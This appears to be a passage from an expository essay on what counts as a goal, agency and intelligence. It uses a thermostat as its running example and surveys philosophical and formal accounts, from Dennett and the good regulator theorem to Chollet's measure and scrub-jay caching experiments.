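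He also compared the thermostat to the numbers zero and one. Nobody needs arithmetic to deal with an empty set or a single object, but starting the number system at two would make the rules of arithmetic more awkward. He thought a general theory of belief is likewise simpler if it includes the trivial cases. The comparison works well if belief forms a single series like the numbers, with thermostats near the beginning and people much further along, but critics deny that it does.

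The best-known of these critics, John Searle, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the thermostat refutes the theory. He said that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that does not distinguish them is false. He added that human beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or confident, rational or superstitious, and that nobody supposes a thermostat has beliefs like these.

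Searle's objection is strong against the claim that a thermostat believes things in exactly the way people do, but weaker against McCarthy's claim that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information as it does about a person. When the sun is on a thermostat, a householder who says it "thinks it's warm in here" conveys something true and useful. Searle would call this a figure of speech, and he and McCarthy disagree about whether it can ever be more than that. McCarthy also assigns beliefs to the machine's internal states, so his account is not purely behavioural, and he says that his kind of definition fits the ordinary use of such terms better than any behavioural one.

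### Two observers of one thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett centred his account on usefulness to an observer. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. One taking the *design stance* assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. One taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants.

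For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals only if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and well. Anyone can adopt the stance towards anything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern's supposed desires add nothing to the prediction, because we already knew that it would stay put.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, uses this idea to complete McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The definition needs an account of goals, which Sutton (2020) gives in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. He says that a system achieves goals if thinking about its outcomes is a more useful way to understand it than thinking about its parts and how they work. Matuschak, in *Rich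 Sutton*, his notes on an earlier version, applies this to the thermostat. The resident of a house does best to think of it as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician who has to repair it does better to think about its parts.

Suppose these two people are watching the thermostat with the running total when the sudden cold spell from the previous section arrives. The resident, who knows only what is on the dial, correctly predicts that the room will be at 20 by the next day. The technician, who knows the wiring and the heat loss of the house, correctly predicts this too, along with how far the room will cool first and how long it will take to recover.

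Now a lamp placed beside the sensor warms it by 3 degrees. The resident still predicts a room temperature of 20 degrees, while the technician correctly predicts 17. The resident can improve the prediction by adding that the thermostat has a false belief about the room, but has to learn about the lamp first, and by then the technician's calculation is just as easy.

By Sutton's definition, then, the thermostat has a goal for the resident but mostly not for the technician, even though it is the same thermostat. Sutton accepts this because he thinks having a goal depends partly on the observer. But a definition of intelligence that relies on his account would also depend partly on the observer, so the thermostat would become less intelligent as its owner learned more about electronics.

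Bedau has three objections to making goals depend on people's interest in a system. Goal-directed systems would then depend on human beings for their existence. Undiscovered organisms would have no goals, since nobody takes an interest in them. And someone who cared deeply about a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl would give it a goal. The first two objections are weaker against Sutton if a system has a goal whenever an observer *would* find it useful to describe it as having one, even if no observer exists. The third is harder to answer, because predicting that the marble will end up at the bottom is far more convenient than predicting its bounces. Under Sutton's wording, then, the marble seems to have a goal, as the thermostat does.

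Dennett tries to keep more objectivity than this. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order, but if that were all they saw, they would miss that many other movements, or a few spoken words, would have placed the same order. Dennett takes this to show that the pattern is real even for an observer who has no practical need of it. A thermostat has such a pattern too, as McCarthy noticed, because many mechanisms produce the same steady temperature, although the thermostat's pattern is very small.

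A thermostat and a chess program make a better contrast. A technician who fully understands a thermostat can stop describing it in terms of goals and lose almost nothing. But a programmer who has the complete code of a strong chess program still predicts its play best by assuming that it will try to win, because following the code by hand would take far too long. The goal description remains useful even to someone who knows the whole mechanism. How useful it is depends on how fast the observer can calculate, so the difference between the two systems is a matter of degree.

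### Turning the idea into a calculation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace the observer's sense of what is useful with a probability. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal its outputs serve. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is one or the other from its behaviour alone. The odds that it is an agent equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of the observed behaviour if it is an agent, divided by the probability of that behaviour if it is a device. They demonstrate the method with objects moving around a small grid.

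Suppose a much simplified thermostat has only two readings, "cold" and "hot", and two responses, "on" and "off". Four rules could link the readings to the responses, and one of them fits what the thermostat does. Suppose the observer also considers four possible goals, and only the goal of a comfortable room fits. If all the rules are equally likely, and all the goals are too, each kind of explanation gives the behaviour a probability of 1/4. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so watching the thermostat for any length of time doesn't change the observer's opinion about whether it has a goal.

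A robot might turn left or right at ten junctions and always take the way to the same exit. There are 1,024 possible rules for turning at the ten junctions, and only one fits the robot's behaviour. With four possible exits, the ratio is 1/4 to 1/1,024, or 256 to 1 in favour of a goal. The robot's goal explains ten separate responses, whereas the thermostat's explained two.

The figures depend on which possibilities the observer considers. With forty possible goals instead of four, the evidence favours a device by 10 to 1 for the thermostat, and still favours an agent by about 26 to 1 for the robot. The thermostat's classification therefore changes, but the evidence for an agent is still much stronger for the robot than for the thermostat. An observer who gave more weight to simple rules, as is usual in such methods, would also have to choose a language for measuring simplicity.

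*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a different test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a leak is useful, but it fails this test because it would stay in place even if it made the leak worse.

The electrician's mistake from the previous section is the right test. Neither thermostat changes its rule when the connection is reversed, so both fail. Ashby's homeostat does change its settings, so by this test it has a much better claim to be an agent.

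This is the only one of the formal proposals that gives a clear reason to exclude ordinary thermostats. But the reason holds only if we consider the finished thermostat by itself. If its designer had known that the connection would be reversed, she would have reversed the thermostat's rule too. We could refuse to count that because the designer did the adapting. But a neural network whose training has ended may also keep its rule when the world changes, and would adapt only if someone trained it again. The test can count such a network as an agent only if it includes the process that produced the network, and we would then need a reason to include training but not design.

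MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give up the yes-or-no question and measure how well a goal predicts a system's choices. They compare the actual choices with those of an imaginary agent that pursues the goal with some amount of random error, set to whatever level fits best. The score for each choice is

log₂(probability that the imaginary agent would make it) − log₂(1 / number of options)

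The second term is what an observer would get by guessing blindly. The measure averages over the situations the system meets and sums over its successive choices.

An on/off thermostat that always responds correctly scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ½, or 1 bit per choice, the highest possible score with two options. If it made the wrong choice one time in ten, it would score about 0.53 bits. It makes sense that a thermometer scores zero with respect to the room's warmth, however accurately it follows the temperature, because its readings have no effect on the room. The robot at its junctions also scores 1 bit per choice, so it and the thermostat each score 10 bits over ten choices. The measure shows how consistently behaviour serves a goal, but not how hard the goal is to reach.

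We also have to decide what counts as a choice. If we treat the marble as "choosing" between rolling towards the centre and away from it, we can predict its choices perfectly by assigning it a goal.

Whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent is a standard puzzle, and Abel and colleagues' *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that such questions can be answered only relative to a frame of reference. The paper examines four properties that philosophers and biologists have considered essential to agency: having a boundary with the surroundings, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting. Whether a system has each property depends on choices that the observer has to make first.

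Classifying the thermostat has already required all of these choices. If the heater is outside its boundary, the thermostat may not supply the energy for its own actions. If the householder is inside, it can change its own set point. Its goal is 20 degrees if we go by the dial and 18 if we go by the room temperature. It adapts if we count a change in the running total, but not if we require a change in the rule. Abel and colleagues do not claim that every frame is equally good, but without a principle for choosing one, the same thermostat can count as an agent or not.

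None of these accounts excludes the thermostat by the meaning of "goal" alone, unless someone adds a boundary or threshold that the account does not supply. The feedback account includes it, and the measures based on prediction give it a modest or surprisingly high rating. The test in *Discovering Agents* gives the strongest grounds for excluding it, because it distinguishes a fixed rule from one that changes when its effects change. That distinction is not arbitrary, but it concerns how a system adapts. Anyone who uses it to exclude the thermostat is arguing that the thermostat pursues its goal too rigidly, rather than that it has no goal.

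## Does coping with uncertainty require learning?

An ordinary thermostat never changes its rule, whereas Ashby's homeostat changes its settings when they fail. The definition may already give a reason to treat them differently, because it requires success in an *uncertain* environment. If some environments are so uncertain that only a system that learns can reach its goals there, a defender could cite them to exclude the thermostat without adding anything to the definition. Whether this argument works depends on what is uncertain for the system.

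### Four kinds of uncertainty

In the table, a *fixed* controller is one whose rule never changes. It may still have a memory, like the thermostat that keeps a running total.

| What is uncertain | Example in the heated house | What a fixed controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Passing disturbances | Somebody opens a door, or the weather turns cold | Correct the effect, if the heater has enough power |
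| Hidden states | The controller has no outdoor sensor | Infer what it can't measure, if its designer knew how the hidden state affects the measurements |
| The workings of the environment | Nobody knows how fast the house loses heat, or an electrician has reversed the wiring | Cope within the range its designer allowed for |
| Situations of a new kind | The room becomes a greenhouse, where humidity matters too | Usually nothing |

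Feedback suits passing disturbances, but a thermostat can't respond until the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive, because some error must occur before the correction starts. They compare two reactions in a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. An engineer could give a thermostat the same advantage by adding an outdoor sensor and a fixed rule for responding to it, so this kind of anticipation doesn't require learning.

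A fixed rule can also handle hidden states. For example, it can calculate the outdoor temperature from the running total. But no rule can separate two hidden causes that have the same effect on everything the controller measures. If a lamp beside the only sensor is always on, a second sensor would help but learning wouldn't, because nothing the controller has measured distinguishes the lamp from a warmer room.

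It is harder to say whether a system needs to learn when it doesn't know how its surroundings work. The thermostat with the running total brings the room to 20 degrees in both a well-sealed house and a draughty one, but it can't recover from reversed wiring. Suppose an engineer writes a program that turns the heater on for ten minutes, checks whether the room gets warmer, and reverses its own rule if the room gets colder. The program never changes, but the way it heats the room all winter depends on what happened in those ten minutes. Whether we say it learns depends on whether we look at the program or at the heating. *Intelligence as adaptation*, a part of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, makes a similar point about a system that learns chess. Its designer has to write algorithms for it, but none of them is an algorithm for playing chess.

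A system can cope with unknown workings in two ways. Its designer can find one rule that is good enough for all the possibilities, or the system can find out which possibility is the actual one, which is already a form of learning. Even learning may not be enough in a new kind of situation. For example, a thermostat without a humidity sensor can't learn to manage a greenhouse.

### The law of requisite variety

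A controller also needs enough different responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a heater has only two settings, off and on, and somebody must choose one for the whole day. There are six kinds of day, and the table gives the temperature at which the room settles.

| Kind of day | Heater off | Heater on |
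|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 |
| 5 | 22 | 28 |
| 6 | 24 | 30 |

The best policy is to turn the heater on for days 1 to 3 and leave it off for days 4 to 6. The room is then always at 20, 22 or 24 degrees. Each temperature appears at most once in each column, so at most two kinds of day can lead to it, one with the heater off and one with it on. With six kinds of day, every policy therefore leads to at least three temperatures.

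*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is the logarithm of the variety, E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances and R for the responses. K is the variety that buffering removes before the controller acts. Without buffering, the example gives log 6 − log 2 = log 3, which is three outcomes again. Now suppose thick insulation evens out the effect of the weather, so that with the heater off the room settles at 14 degrees on the three colder kinds of day and at 20 on the three milder ones. If the heater still adds 6 degrees, two settings are enough to keep the room at 20 every day.

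Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that this is a "limited tautology" and not a general law, and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss better options. The first objection seems right. The limit follows from counting, and it is as high as three only because no temperature occurs twice in the same column. But a tautology can still be useful. From this one, the householder can work out that using the switch more cleverly won't make up for the missing settings.

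The law doesn't require learning. A list with six entries, one for each kind of day, achieves the best possible result. A system that had studied the weather for years but had only two settings could do no better than the list.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby made a stronger claim. According to their abstract, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning roughly that the two have the same structure. They inferred that a brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. Later writers often leave out these conditions. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), for example, credits Conant and Ashby with the view that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. If that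 were true, even a thermostat would need a model of the house, and any system that didn't start with a model would have to learn one.

What they proved is much more modest, and the heater with two settings is enough to explain it. Let S be the kind of day, R the heater's setting and Z the resulting temperature, which S and R determine together. Each kind of day has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each setting on each kind of day, so it may choose at random. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

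H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the temperature is always the same.

The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes turns the heater on and sometimes leaves it off on the same kind of day, and that this leads to two different temperatures. Choosing the setting that leads to the more common of the two temperatures a little more often would make the outcomes less spread out. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all.
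2. So on any one kind of day, all the settings that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same temperature. It could then use just one of them every time without making the outcomes any more spread out. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state, or R = h(S) for some function h.

If all six kinds of day are equally likely, h is the policy of turning the heater on for days 1 to 3 and off for days 4 to 6. Conant and Ashby call this a model because the regulator's actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But it is a very poor model in the ordinary sense, because nobody could tell from the heater's setting whether it was day 1 or day 3, or predict anything about tomorrow.

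The function can even be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models*. If a house were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 degrees all year without heating, the simplest optimal regulator would be a switch stuck at "off". By this standard, the switch would be a model of the weather. The theorem also doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Low entropy only means that the outcome varies little, so a heater that held the room at a steady 35 degrees would do as well as one that held it at 20.

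johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains where the popular reading goes wrong. An optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness behaves *as if* it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response. It doesn't follow that anything inside the regulator works out the state. The post proposes a modified theorem with a condition under which the best minimal regulator really does have to build a model internally. Another recent version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The paper is careful to add that this particular interpretation is possible and not compulsory, which puts the regulator in much the same position as McCarthy's thermostat.

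Conant and Ashby's comments on the theorem were more careful than their title. They allowed that a regulator could be just as successful without being a model, though it would be unnecessarily complex. They also said that if the probabilities change slowly, the best regulator has to change with them. This comes closest to requiring learning, but a timer that switched from a winter list to a summer list every April could meet the requirement.

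Control engineers use internal models. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises one of their results, that they can build a reliable regulator around an internal model, which may or may not adapt, if the system meets certain conditions. A model is therefore one good way to regulate a system, but this doesn't mean that every working controller needs one.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

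Richens and colleagues prove a result closer to what Conant and Ashby wanted, but about a different kind of system. They challenge the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations of it.

Their environment has a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability P of each possible next state. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always has at least two actions and can observe the state completely.

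The agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. They assume only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational or works in any particular way. Competent means that for every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent would.

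Anyone who can query such an agent can reconstruct the probabilities from its choices alone, by offering it two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most three times in ten presses or more than three times. A competent agent will choose the likelier goal, at least when one is much likelier than the other. Repeating the offer with other numbers in place of three shows where its choice switches, which gives an estimate of the probability.

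The error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.75 when the agent can manage only two subgoals in a row, so the estimate is worthless. The limit falls to about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and to about 0.03 with 501. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 501 subgoals, each such probability can be estimated from its behaviour to within 0.1. For a rare event with a P of 0.01, however, the limit with 51 subgoals and a δ of 0.1 is 0.02, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened.

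Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of competence. Even so, the reconstructed probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment was tiny, but the experiment suggests that the result does not depend entirely on an agent being competent at every goal.

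None of this applies to a thermostat, which has one goal and no sequence of subgoals. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent needs to achieve something only in the next step, the probabilities can't be inferred even from perfect choices. Their proof constructs an agent that makes the best choice whatever the probabilities are. A narrow controller can therefore work very well without containing a model of its environment.

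They describe the general agent as having "learned" its model, but the proof concerns only the information in the agent's choices, not how it got there. An engineer who knew all the probabilities could have programmed the agent by hand. Nobody could do this in any realistic environment, so learning is a practical necessity for such an agent rather than a logical one. The proof also doesn't establish what an agent must know when part of the environment is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to that case, according to its title.

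Since the probabilities never change, the theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment. An earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt covers changes in the environment. Richens and colleagues report that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have a causal model, and that adapting to them requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. The lamp beside the thermostat illustrates the difference. Normally the room and the sensor warm up together, and knowing this is enough for most purposes. Once somebody brings in a lamp, it matters that a warm room heats the sensor but a warm sensor doesn't heat the room.

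### Godfrey-Smith on environmental complexity

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith connects uncertainty to intelligence through evolution. In his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), he argues that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. He calls an environment complex if it is heterogeneous, meaning that it can be in many different states.

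Flexible behaviour is worthwhile when the environment varies enough to matter and also provides reliable enough cues about how it is varying, so complexity alone is not sufficient. For example, a small mammal's winter coat might be white or brown in a place where half of all winters are snowy. An animal that is always white would match its surroundings in half of winters, while one whose coat colour follows an autumn cue that is right 80 per cent of the time would match in 80 per cent. But if 90 per cent of winters were snowy, the animal that is always white would match more often, and the flexible one would do better to ignore the cue.

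The coat example also suggests an objection. Growing a different coat in response to a cue deals with complexity, but it hardly counts as cognition. A tortoise's shell buffers it against many different attackers, like insulation in Ashby's law. So environmental complexity alone can't explain why some animals evolved cognition and others shells. Godfrey-Smith can reply that his thesis is about what cognition is for where it exists, and doesn't imply that complexity always produces it. This is a fair reply, but it means we can't identify an intelligent system just by observing that it copes with a complex environment.

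Richens and colleagues speculate, based on their theorem, that simple navigation could have been enough to produce advanced cognition, if animals had to succeed at many either-or tasks on the first attempt because failure might kill them. They present no biological evidence that this happened. Other theories trace advanced cognition to particular pressures, such as uncertain food supplies or a complicated social life.

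### A thermostat that learns

Neither uncertainty nor successful regulation guarantees learning, so a defender of the definition could add learning as an explicit requirement. *Self-tuning* controllers, which adjust their own settings by measuring how the system they control responds, are a good test of this requirement.

Consider a thermostat with an outdoor sensor and the following rule:

heating = h × (20 − outdoor temperature) + 0.9 (20 − T)

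T is again the room temperature, and h is the controller's estimate of how fast the house loses heat. In the original house, the correct h is 0.1. With the correct h, the first term replaces exactly the heat that escapes from a room at 20 degrees, so a change in the weather does not affect the room.

Then a window starts to leak, and the true value becomes 0.12. The controller can discover this from its own records. Every hour it calculates

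measured heat loss = (heat supplied − rise in room temperature) ÷ (indoor − outdoor temperature)

If the room stayed at 20 while it was 0 outside and the heater supplied 2.4 units, the answer is 2.4 ÷ 20 = 0.12. Since real measurements contain errors, the controller moves h only a fifth of the way towards each new result.

Suppose the leak starts just as the outdoor temperature drops from 0 to −10. The room cools to about 19.6 over two hours, but h is rising, and the room is back at 20 within a day. The weather turns mild, and when an identical cold spell arrives a week later, the room stays at 20 throughout. The thermostat with the running total dipped the same way every time, whereas this one has improved with practice and kept the improvement.

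Heat loss is a lasting property of the house, whereas the weather soon changes, so a record of the heat loss remains useful on later occasions. Keeping such a record is most of what people mean when they say that a system has learned something. One could still object that the heat loss is just another hidden state, which the controller infers in the same way as the weather is inferred through the running total, and mathematically there is little difference between the two.

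The controller still learns only how leaky the house is, which it stores as h. Suppose an electrician reverses the wiring in a sound house when it is 0 outside and 20 in the room. When the controller calls for 2 units of heat, the unit removes 2 instead, and another 2 escape through the walls, so the room starts to cool by 4 degrees an hour. The formula then gives (2 + 4) ÷ 20 = 0.3, as though the house had become three times as leaky. The controller raises h and calls for more heat, which cools the room even faster.

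### Is learning the dividing line?

The computer scientist Pei Wang has probably done the most to base a definition of intelligence on adaptation. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) counts a system as intelligent if it can adapt despite having too little knowledge and too few resources, such as time, for the problems it faces. This condition has three parts. The system is finite, so it has to manage limited memory and speed. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer may come too late to be useful. It is also open, so the tasks and information it receives can have any content, as long as they come in a form it can take in.

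Wang treats a constant ability, however impressive, as the opposite of intelligence. Examples are instinct in an animal and ordinary computation in a machine. He explicitly doesn't want a definition under which conventional computers are already slightly intelligent. He also doesn't think that an intelligent system always performs better. In an environment that hardly changes, a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one neither kind works. Adaptation helps when things change, but not too fast or too radically. For Wang, a system that sensibly adjusts to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse.

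The self-tuning thermostat meets some of this. It is finite, it has to respond before the room gets cold, the heat loss is unknown when it starts, and its ability changes. But it isn't open, because it accepts only three measurements and has one task, for which its designer gave it a complete procedure, including the formula for correcting h. Wang would therefore exclude it because it cannot take on new tasks, even though it meets the requirement to learn.

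Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far but finds the word "adaptation" too loose, since sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by natural selection. He proposes to add that the adaptation must be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the system or someone else can freely impose conditions on how it reaches its goal. His examples are doing the dishes without breaking them and doing the dishes before noon. The thermostat fails this test because the householder can turn the dial but can't ask for 20 degrees by seven o'clock using as little gas as possible, unless an engineer has provided for that request.

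If intelligence is nothing but learning, a system loses its intelligence once it has nothing left to learn, which is odd. *Intelligence as adaptation* suggests plotting a system's problem-solving ability over time and treating the slope as its intelligence. By this measure, the self-tuning thermostat has some intelligence on the day the window starts to leak and none the next day, when h is correct. A human expert who has stopped improving would also have none. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another response to Wang, argues that success at tasks should count for a little more than he allows, partly because we call human experts and capable animals intelligent.

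Learning is also harder to observe than success. If the installer measures the leaking house and sets h to 0.12 by hand, a thermostat that can't learn will behave exactly like the self-tuning one through the next cold spell. *Intelligence as adaptation* notes that a test at a single moment usually can't show whether a computer's ability is built in or learned. To tell the two thermostats apart, an observer would have to change the house or wait for it to change. The criterion can still be behavioural, but only if it covers how the system responds when its old rule stops working.

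The AI researcher François Chollet combines learning with success in his definition of intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from them. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. In his view, skill by itself proves little, since a designer can produce as much of it as desired with enough built-in knowledge or training. The paper also presents a set of puzzles, known as ARC, to test for intelligence in his sense. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

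On Chollet's definition, the self-tuning thermostat does well in one respect. It needs only about a day of experience to adjust to a house, while a person who had never used a heater might take weeks to learn to hold a room at 20 degrees by hand. But the thermostat's designer supplied the whole equation except for one number. A new house differs from the old one only in that number, so the thermostat has very little generalising to do, and its scope is a single task. Its score would therefore be tiny, though apparently not zero. A version that moved h half of the way towards each measurement, instead of a fifth, would score slightly higher as long as the measurements were accurate. Both versions learn, but their scores are low because so much was built in and they could learn to do so little else.

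## What do long-term goals add to short-term ones?

A long-term goal changes what a system does only when it conflicts with a short-term one. A defender of the definition could therefore require that a system give something up now to get something better later. None of the thermostats discussed so far does this, so the requirement would exclude them without demanding learning.

### Now against later

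Economists and computer scientists often describe this choice with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the factor is γ and the reward arrives after n steps, then

present value = γⁿ × reward

Suppose a system can have either 10 units of reward now or 100 units after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the 100 units are worth 12.2 now, so the system waits. With a factor of 0.85, they are worth only 3.9, so it takes the 10. The values differ this much because the system applies the factor once for each of the 20 steps. It would wait up to 21 steps for the 100 units with the first factor, but only up to 14 with the second.

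The second system may be as intelligent as the first. Both may know exactly when the 100 units will arrive, and both choose what is worth more to them. They differ in how much they value future rewards. Impatience can also be the better policy. If there is a 15 per cent risk at every step that the larger reward will disappear, waiting yields 3.9 units on average, so taking the 10 is better. Someone who sees only that a system took the 10 can't tell whether it is impatient, expects the 100 to disappear, or doesn't know that the 100 was coming.

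So a definition of intelligence probably shouldn't require a system to care about the distant future. It could more reasonably require the ability to reach distant goals when the system has them. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, divides this ability into *solving*, which deals short-sightedly with one piece of a goal at a time, and *planning*, which breaks a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals. Solving alone is enough for some goals. A walker who wants to reach the top of a smooth hill can simply keep going up. But a walker who wants to reach a house across a river may first have to walk away from it to get to a bridge, and someone who only ever moved closer to the house would get stuck on the bank. (The "time horizons" that the research organisation METR reports for AI models measure how long a task takes a skilled person, not how far ahead a goal lies.)

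### A heater with a weather forecast

A heating controller can make the same kind of detour as the walk to the bridge. This example uses the room from the earlier sections, which loses a tenth of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures every hour, with a heater that supplies at most 2.5 units. It is 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, and the forecast is for five hours at −10.

Full power can't hold the room at 20 degrees in that weather. An ordinary thermostat doesn't respond to the cold until it arrives, and even if it then goes straight to full power, the room falls to 18.0 degrees. A controller with the forecast can use the equation for the room to calculate what would happen if it went to full power earlier.

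| Head start | Warmest | Coldest | Largest gap from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 hour | 20.5 | 18.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 hours | 20.9 | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 21.3 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 hours | 21.6 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

If the controller is instructed to keep the largest gap from the target temperature as small as possible, it starts heating three hours early. It makes the room too warm now so that it will be less cold later. Engineers call this method model predictive control. The controller usually recalculates whenever a new forecast comes in, and carries out only the first part of each plan.

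This controller compares several possible futures and chooses one, so it is hard to deny that it plans. Yet it consists of one equation and a short program that tries five options, and it never learns. Requiring a system to trade a near goal against a far one would exclude most household thermostats but not this controller. Requiring a longer horizon wouldn't help much either, because a similar program could manage an underground tank that stores summer heat for the winter. That program would plan further ahead than most animals do, mainly because large tanks cool slowly.

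### Far-sighted behaviour without foresight

The heating controller calculates the future outcome before it acts, but many animals act in ways that serve a distant outcome without calculating it. A digger wasp, for example, stocks a burrow with food for young that it will never meet. Scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later, have an innate urge to hide things, and will even hide stones if they have no suitable food. The urge presumably spread because jays that hid food survived lean periods more often. The long-term outcome therefore explains why the behaviour exists, but no jay needs to know about it.

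Learning can also produce far-sighted behaviour without foresight. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes a simulated animal that can take a small reward at once or wait for a better one. At first it waits only by chance. But waiting leads to a situation in which the better reward is available, and this situation gradually becomes rewarding in itself, which strengthens the habit of waiting.

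The same process works over longer delays. In the earlier example with a factor of 0.9, the situation one step before the 100 units gets a value of 90, the one before that 81, and so on. After enough repetitions, the situation twenty steps back has a value of 12.2, so the system gives up an immediate 10 units. It stores one number for each situation and never represents the 100 units ahead.

Researchers have found it very difficult to demonstrate foresight in animals, because they have to find behaviour that suits a future need but that neither an inherited urge nor past rewards could have produced.

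### Where scrub jays hide their breakfast

Raby and colleagues made the best-known attempt in 2007, with eight western scrub jays. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. On six consecutive mornings, each jay had access to one of two rooms. For the first two hours it found food in one room and none in the other, and for the rest of the day it could eat freely. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, it could hide food in both rooms.

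Until that evening the jays had received only powdered food, which they couldn't hide. When they got whole pine nuts, they hid an average of about 16.3 in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to the review *Time in mind*. If the jays had no preference, a difference this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

The jays may only have associated one of the rooms with hunger, and hidden food wherever they had been hungry. Science News' *Bird Plans* describes a second experiment in which both rooms offered breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other always had kibble. When the jays could hide both foods, they hid more of each in the room that had not offered it.

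The design is strong because the jays had only one chance to hide food, so they couldn't have learned from finding it again the next morning. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may simply tend to hide a food where they haven't found it before, a tendency known as compensatory caching. Such an inherited tendency would be useful, since spreading each food widely protects it against thieves that raid only one type. Amodio and colleagues mention that wild American crows carried walnuts up to two kilometres before hiding them, and that nobody saw crows hide any near the walnut trees.

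Amodio and colleagues tested the two explanations with nine Eurasian jays, a species related to scrub jays. The birds visited three rooms in rotation over nine days, while the food on offer alternated from day to day. With this rotation, a jay making up for past shortages would hide food in the opposite pattern to a jay planning for the future. The jays' choices best fitted an even spread over the three rooms, and eight of the same birds did the same in a second experiment that compared food with no food. These results support neither explanation, but they don't refute the scrub jay result, because Eurasian jays may behave differently and the new schedule was harder to follow. Other species differ too, and *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays do not pass the breakfast test.

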